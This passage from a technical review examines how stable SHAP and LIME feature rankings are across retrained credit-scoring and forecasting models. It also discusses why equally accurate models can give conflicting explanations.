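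In credit scoring, *CredWise* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.996 between SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018, even though the distribution of some inputs had shifted. By contrast, when Tahvildari retrained a random forest on deliberately altered credit data in a pilot study, the model's explanations changed substantially while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Results from forecasting are also mixed. Gu and colleagues' rankings were steady over 30 refits, which shared much of their data. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes a study of real-estate investment trusts in which the important variables changed between the financial crisis, the low-interest-rate years and the pandemic. According to *SHAP-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust Interpretability in Asset Pricing* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis,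 shifting attributions led to costly portfolio adjustments during the 2020 market shock.

SHAP values for a forecast don't use the outcomes, so steady importance doesn't show that a model still works. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) found nearly identical SHAP importance in the two halves of its test period and took this as strong evidence that the economic relationships behind the model had remained valid. This comparison can detect a change in the inputs, but a change in their relation to returns appears only in the forecast errors.

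### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Training can produce many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a feature ranking may describe only the one the owner happened to get. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models' AUCs were all between 0.774 and 0.781. Kendall's W for their SHAP rankings was 0.9775, where 1 means identical rankings.

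With 79 features, that still means a feature typically moves 3.4 places, and some move much more than others. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models, and an indicator for an eight-month payment delay, which applied to only two accounts, ranked last in all of them. But one repayment indicator had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Features with stable ranks at the top and bottom of the list raise W, so a high W is weak evidence that the ranks in the middle are stable.

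*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that some of this can't be avoided. Suppose two equally accurate models use income and debt ratio, and one relies more on income while the other relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when retraining produces the other one. A ranking that never changes must either misdescribe one of the models or declare a tie. (The paper calls a ranking complete if it puts every pair of features in order, which is unrelated to attributions adding up to a forecast difference.)

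The ranking of correlated features is a coin flip only when they are also equally important. In one artificial credit data set, income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order flipped in only 8 percent of cases. In data from the lender Lending Club, three correlated pairs all had a stable order because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. In a simulation where several income measures were similarly useful, 43.2 percent of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models was used.

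Fixing the training seed makes the ranking repeat without removing the ambiguity. Fifty XGBoost models trained without random sampling were identical, but the ranking flips returned when the models were trained on different 80 percent samples of the data. The paper recommends averaging importance over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That average no longer describes the single model in use, but an owner can solve this by also averaging the models' forecasts. SHAP values are linear in the model, so if all the models share a background sample, averaging their signed SHAP values gives the exact SHAP values for the average forecast.

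*Deep learning model fragility* (2023), a Bank of England paper, found the same problem in neural networks. Networks that differed only in arbitrary settings, such as the seed, made similar predictions but had different explanations. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) examined sparse decision trees on credit data from the scoring company FICO. A purchased external risk score was the strongest predictor. But the analysis suggested that other features could easily replace it, so a bank that looked at only one model's ranking might have kept paying for the score unnecessarily.

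### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can rank features differently even if each gives the same ranking on every run. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. This is only moderate agreement, because two random lists of ten from the study's 17 features would share about six. The rank correlation on the eight shared features was 0.43 and not statistically significant. It also leaves out the largest discrepancy, home ownership, which LIME ranked first and SHAP ranked 11th.

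The study concludes that the two methods together support claims about which features matter, but not about their order. This is reasonable for a short list of data to monitor, but it doesn't help an applicant who asks for the main reason for a lender's decision. LIME estimates local effects, while SHAP assigns each feature a share of the credit for the prediction, so the lender has to decide which of these the applicant is asking about before choosing a method.
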